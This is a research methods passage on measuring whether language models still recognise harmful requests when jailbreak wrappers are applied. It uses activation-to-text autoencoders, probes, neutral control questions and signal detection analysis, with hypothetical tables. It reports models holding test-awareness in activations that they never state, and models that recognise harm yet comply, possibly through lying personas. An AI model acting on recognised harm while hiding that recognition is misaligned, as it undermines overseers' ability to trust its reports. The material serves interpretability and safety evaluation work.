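The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of

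|*h* − *ĥ*|²

The writer is therefore rewarded for descriptions that help the second model reconstruct the activations. The main advantage over a probe is that nobody has to label activations as "harmful" or "harmless" first. The training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so the group first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

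The researcher would translate activations from the normal copy of the conversation into text descriptions, using activations from the end of the request, the start of the answer and a few tokens in between. A separate model would then label whether each description presents the request as dangerous or forbidden. Descriptions that only name the topic must not count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, because many descriptions mentioned an exam-like format without mentioning a test. Their final grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

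Because nobody can observe the model's true belief, the researchers changed things that ought to raise or lower it and checked whether the descriptions followed. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use. They tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and they rose or fell when the activations were pushed toward or away from test awareness. In seven of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed the belief in the translated activations while none stated it in words. A study of harm could copy this approach by comparing harmful and benign requests wrapped in jailbreaks, softening the harmful requests in steps, and pushing activations along the harmfulness direction.

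The descriptions also often include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and points that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right. The writer might also infer more than the activation contains. Given an activation that encodes burglary vocabulary, it could add that the request is dangerous because such requests usually are, even if the model under study had made no such judgment. Testing benign requests that use the same vocabulary, also wrapped in the jailbreak, would show whether this happens.

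How the researcher combines results across tokens also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions qualified. If a harm label were wrongly applied to 1% of tokens in harmless items, independently for each token, this rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of those items. Random sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. In a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model's responses openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the statement. Choosing a small set of positions in advance avoids both problems. It also reduces computation, since each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Training the pair for Gemma-3-27B took another day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

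Two related methods are LatentQA and the Jacobian lens. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, so a researcher could ask it directly whether the model regards a request as harmful. But leading questions are again a problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders of this kind, simple rewordings moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction, and the decoders sometimes made up confident explanations based on the question. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses one linear map per layer, so it is less able to make up an explanation than a full language model, but it outputs words rather than an account of what the model concluded.

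### Controls for the question

The experimenter asks the same branch a neutral question of the same form, such as "Does the request above ask for a list of steps?" The correct answer must be known for each item, and it should be "yes" for half of them. If the model answers the neutral question well under attack but fails the harm question, the wrapper has affected something specific to harm. If it fails both, the wrapper may have stopped it from answering questions properly at all, and its harm verdicts can't show whether it recognized the harm.

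The wording also needs to vary, because a model may simply prefer one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which examines when models decide to act, separates such a preference from a real threshold by reversing the meaning of the answers. Applied to harm, one version would ask whether the request could cause harm and the other whether it is free of harm. A preference for "no" makes the model look slow to report harm in one version and quick in the other. If the measured thresholds are *t* + *b* and *t* − *b*, then

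*t* = half their sum, and *b* = half their difference

where *t* is the threshold on the evidence and *b* is the preference for the word. Thresholds of 0.76 and 0.20, for instance, would mean an evidence threshold of 0.48 and a word preference of 0.28. A villain who enjoys saying "yes" could shift *b* without any change in how the model judges harm.

The experimenter should use the same wordings inside and outside the attack, and measure the model's threshold afresh in both settings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* found that a model's threshold on the paper's own test did not consistently predict its threshold on four other benchmarks, with correlations near zero on three of them.

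### Controls for the probe

The long-input failures in Gemini's probes showed that a faulty probe can easily be mistaken for a model's failure to recognize harm. To guard against this, the experimenter uses four wrappers, such as a persona, a fictional scene, a code task and a professional briefing. She fits one probe on plain requests only. She then fits others on three of the wrappers and tests each on the fourth, leaving out a different wrapper each time. Each wrapper contains both harmful and benign requests, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the wrapper.

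If the plain-request probe fails inside a wrapper but the probe fitted on the other three wrappers succeeds, the activations contained information about harm that the first probe missed. If only a probe fitted in the same wrapper succeeds, the model may represent harm differently there, or the probe may have learned a quirk of its training examples. If every probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that no linear probe can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that translated activations might reveal some information that linear probes can't read.

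Choosing the probe's layer requires the same care. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their factuality probe partly by how well the probe classified general questions inside the conversations they wanted to study. This gives the probe its best chance of working in the new context, and it is fair as long as the results come from different questions than those used to choose the layer.

An easy comparison is a classifier that uses only the words of the request and has no access to the model. Laubrock ran such classifiers alongside his probes, and these classifiers also separated the human and AI texts well. In a harm experiment, a probe that does no better than word counts shows only that the activations encode the words. The remedy is to write pairs of harmful and benign requests that share nearly all their words but differ in purpose.

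### Carry-over and the recognize-but-comply rate

With every readout recorded for every item, both quantities are simple proportions:

carry-over = (items flagged outside and inside) ÷ (items flagged outside)

recognize-but-comply rate = (items the model flagged and helped with) ÷ (items the model helped with)

"Outside" refers to the separate question, and "inside" refers to whichever in-attack readout the experimenter uses. The recognize-but-comply rate can be calculated with either kind of flag. Papers that say a model knows a request is harmful, based on its answer to a separate question, are in effect reporting the outside version.

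In a hypothetical result, the model flags 180 of the 200 wrapped harmful requests when asked in a separate conversation and 110 when asked in a branch.

| | Flagged inside | Not flagged inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outside | 105 | 75 | 180 |
| Not flagged outside | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Carry-over is 105 ÷ 180, or 58%. From the totals alone, it could have been anywhere from 50% to 61%. With this many items, chance variation in the experimenter's choice of requests adds an uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way.

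The 58% carry-over rate is best compared with the rate for the 20 items that the model did not flag outside the attack. It flagged 5 of those (25%) inside, so the two judgments are related, though the small group makes the strength of the relation uncertain. The 58% alone would not show this, because the model flagged 55% of all items inside the attack, and carry-over would have been 55% even if the judgments were unrelated.

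Now suppose the model helps with 160 of the 200 requests.

| | Number | Flagged outside | Flagged inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps | 160 | 144 (90%) | 76 (47.5%) |
| Model does not help | 40 | 36 (90%) | 34 (85%) |

Judged by the separate question, the model recognised the harm in 90% of the cases where it helped, compared with 47.5% when judged by the branched question. The bottom row shows that the separate judgment is unrelated to whether the model helps, which the headline rate would hide. Outside the attack, the model flags 90% of the items whether or not it goes on to help. Inside the attack, it flags 47.5% of the items it helps with and 85% of those it doesn't, so that judgment is related to the outcome. A real experiment could come out differently, but this comparison requires nothing extra and directly tests whether a readout picks up anything relevant to behaviour.

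### False alarms and the threshold for saying "harmful"

Suppose the model also flags 60 of 200 wrapped benign requests in the separate conversation but only 10 in the branch. It has then become less willing to call anything harmful, so the example no longer suggests that the wrapper destroyed much of the model's recognition.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates two reasons for a change in hit rate. It usually assumes that every request produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the judge. This amount follows a bell curve for harmless requests and another bell curve, equally wide but centred higher, for harmful ones. The judge says "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

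Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative *c* means a judge who is quick to say "harmful", and a positive *c* one who is slow. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

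*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For the separate question, *z*(0.90) = 1.282 and *z*(0.30) = −0.524. For the branched question, *z*(0.55) = 0.126 and *z*(0.05) = −1.645.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Branched question | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | 0.76 |

Inside the attack, the model's sensitivity has hardly changed. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as it does outside, but it needs more evidence before it says "harmful". If the experimenter could lower the inside threshold until the false-alarm rate was back at 30%, the formula predicts that the model would flag about 179 of the 200 harmful requests, and carry-over would have to be at least 88%. A carry-over of 58% can therefore come from a higher threshold, with almost no loss of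 sensitivity.

With 200 items of each kind, the difference between the two sensitivities is uncertain by about ±0.45, so a moderate loss of sensitivity could go undetected. Reducing the uncertainty to ±0.2 would take about a thousand pairs. The 1.14 change in threshold is far too large to be due to chance.

The result also covers all 200 harmful requests, but the claim is only about the 160 that the model helped with. For those, using the same false-alarm rates, sensitivity is 1.81 outside the jailbreak and 1.58 inside it. We would expect the inside figure to be somewhat lower if weak evidence of harm makes the model both less likely to flag a request and more likely to help.

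When a judge flags everything, as Qwen2.5-72B did in the SAGE experiment, *z*(1) is infinite and the formulas give no finite result. The usual fix, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. A judge that flags 200 of 200 items then has a hit rate of 200.5 ÷ 201, or 99.8%.

### Signal detection in studies of refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these formulas in their study of system prompts, counting a refusal as the judge's "yes". Average sensitivity stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across the eight kinds of prompt, while the threshold ranged from 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing to 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. Making the instructions more specific, with a fallback for doubtful cases, lowered the threshold from 0.51 to 0.36 and left sensitivity about the same. This pattern matches the invented example, although a system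 prompt changes the context much less than a jailbreak does. The jailbreak experiment would count harm verdicts instead of refusals.

Gondil's study is closer in design. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Here a hit is a refusal that the model had predicted. Llama 3.1 405B had a sensitivity of 3.29, well above GPT-5.2's 2.40, but only 80% of its predictions were correct, compared with 89% of GPT-5.2's, because it predicted refusal far too often. Ranking the two models by how often judgment and behaviour agreed would therefore have wrongly put GPT-5.2 ahead.

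The same study also shows why the choice of requests matters. Sensitivity fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Claude Sonnet 4's errors peaked at requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful", and in nearly all its errors overall, it predicted a refusal that did not happen. The study involved no jailbreak, so what a model says it would do can differ from what it does even on ordinary requests. An experimenter who used only blatantly harmful requests would learn little, because sensitivity would be high both inside and outside the attack. With only borderline requests, the experimenter might blame the wrapper for a gap that exists without it. Asking the same questions about the plain versions of the requests shows how much of the gap is present without the wrapper.

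### When the equal-width assumption fails

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't show whether the two bell curves have the same width. Harmful requests could plausibly vary more than harmless ones if some are blatant and some subtle. If their curve is about 1.4 times as wide, raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 5% would leave about 138 harmful requests flagged. The model in the example flagged only 110, so part of the drop would be a real loss of sensitivity. With equal widths, the prediction is 113, which is why the same data looked like a change of threshold alone.

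A different model of the judge leads even further away. Suppose recognition is all or nothing: the model either recognizes the harm in a request or doesn't, and when it doesn't, it says "harmful" at the rate at which it flags harmless requests. The recognized share is then

(*H* − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*)

which gives 86% outside and 53% inside. On this reading, the wrapper wiped out recognition for about a third of the requests. The counts are identical, and the choice between "it still knew" and "it often didn't" depends entirely on which description of the judge is right.

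Graded answers can help settle this. The experimenter asks for a harm rating from 1 to 5, as Gondil did, or, with an open model, reads the probability the model assigns to "yes". Each cutoff gives a pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate produces a curve if evidence comes in degrees and a straight line if recognition is all or nothing. The area under the plot is the AUROC from the long-conversation studies. It measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request and doesn't assume any particular shape. In the equal-width case, sensitivities of 1.81 and 1.77 both correspond to an area of about 0.90.

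The experimenter can also shift the threshold by stating a base rate, telling the model that 10%, 50% or 90% of the requests in the set are harmful and then repeating the question. Laubrock found that models respond to such statements, though base models typically adjusted less than they should and most post-trained models adjusted more.

Signal detection can also reveal a model that reverses its labels. A reluctance to say "harmful" affects answers to both harmful and benign requests, so it can't by itself push sensitivity below zero. Sensitivity is negative when the model calls benign requests harmful more often than it does harmful ones. Such a model still distinguishes the two but has the labels reversed, as Laubrock argues for the models that ranked his texts in reverse order. A persona that lies about harm could produce this pattern, and an experimenter who looked only at hits would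 mistake it for lost recognition.

### Results that would support each conclusion

The experimenter should write down what each outcome would mean before running the test set. The clearest cases look like this:

| Measurement inside the wrapper | Recognition lost | Recognition survives | Instrument failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched harm question | Sensitivity near zero, high on the plain versions | Sensitivity close to that on the plain versions | Verdict depends on the wording |
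| Neutral question | Answered well | Answered well | Answered badly |
| Probe from other wrappers | Near chance | Separates harmful from benign | Works in some wrappers and not others |
| Translated activations | Danger mentioned equally often for harmful and benign items | Danger mentioned mainly for harmful items | Danger mentioned wherever the vocabulary is violent |

Sensitivity matters more here than carry-over. If carry-over is low but sensitivity is largely unchanged, the wrapper has mainly changed the model's threshold, as in the invented example under equal widths. A recognize-but-comply gap also requires recognition to persist among the items the model helped with.

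Mixed results can also be informative. If the branched question has high sensitivity but the probe and the translated activations detect nothing in the normal copy, the most likely explanation is that the question produced the recognition and the separate judgment did not carry over in any way that matters for the model's behaviour. If the probe detects harm at the end of the request but not at the start of the answer, the model registered the harm but the information did not reach the start of the answer, as seems to happen with adversarial suffixes. If the probe detects harm at both places but the model denies it in the branch, the model may be playing a character who lies, or the probe may be responding to violent words. The wrapped benign requests are included to distinguish these two explanations.
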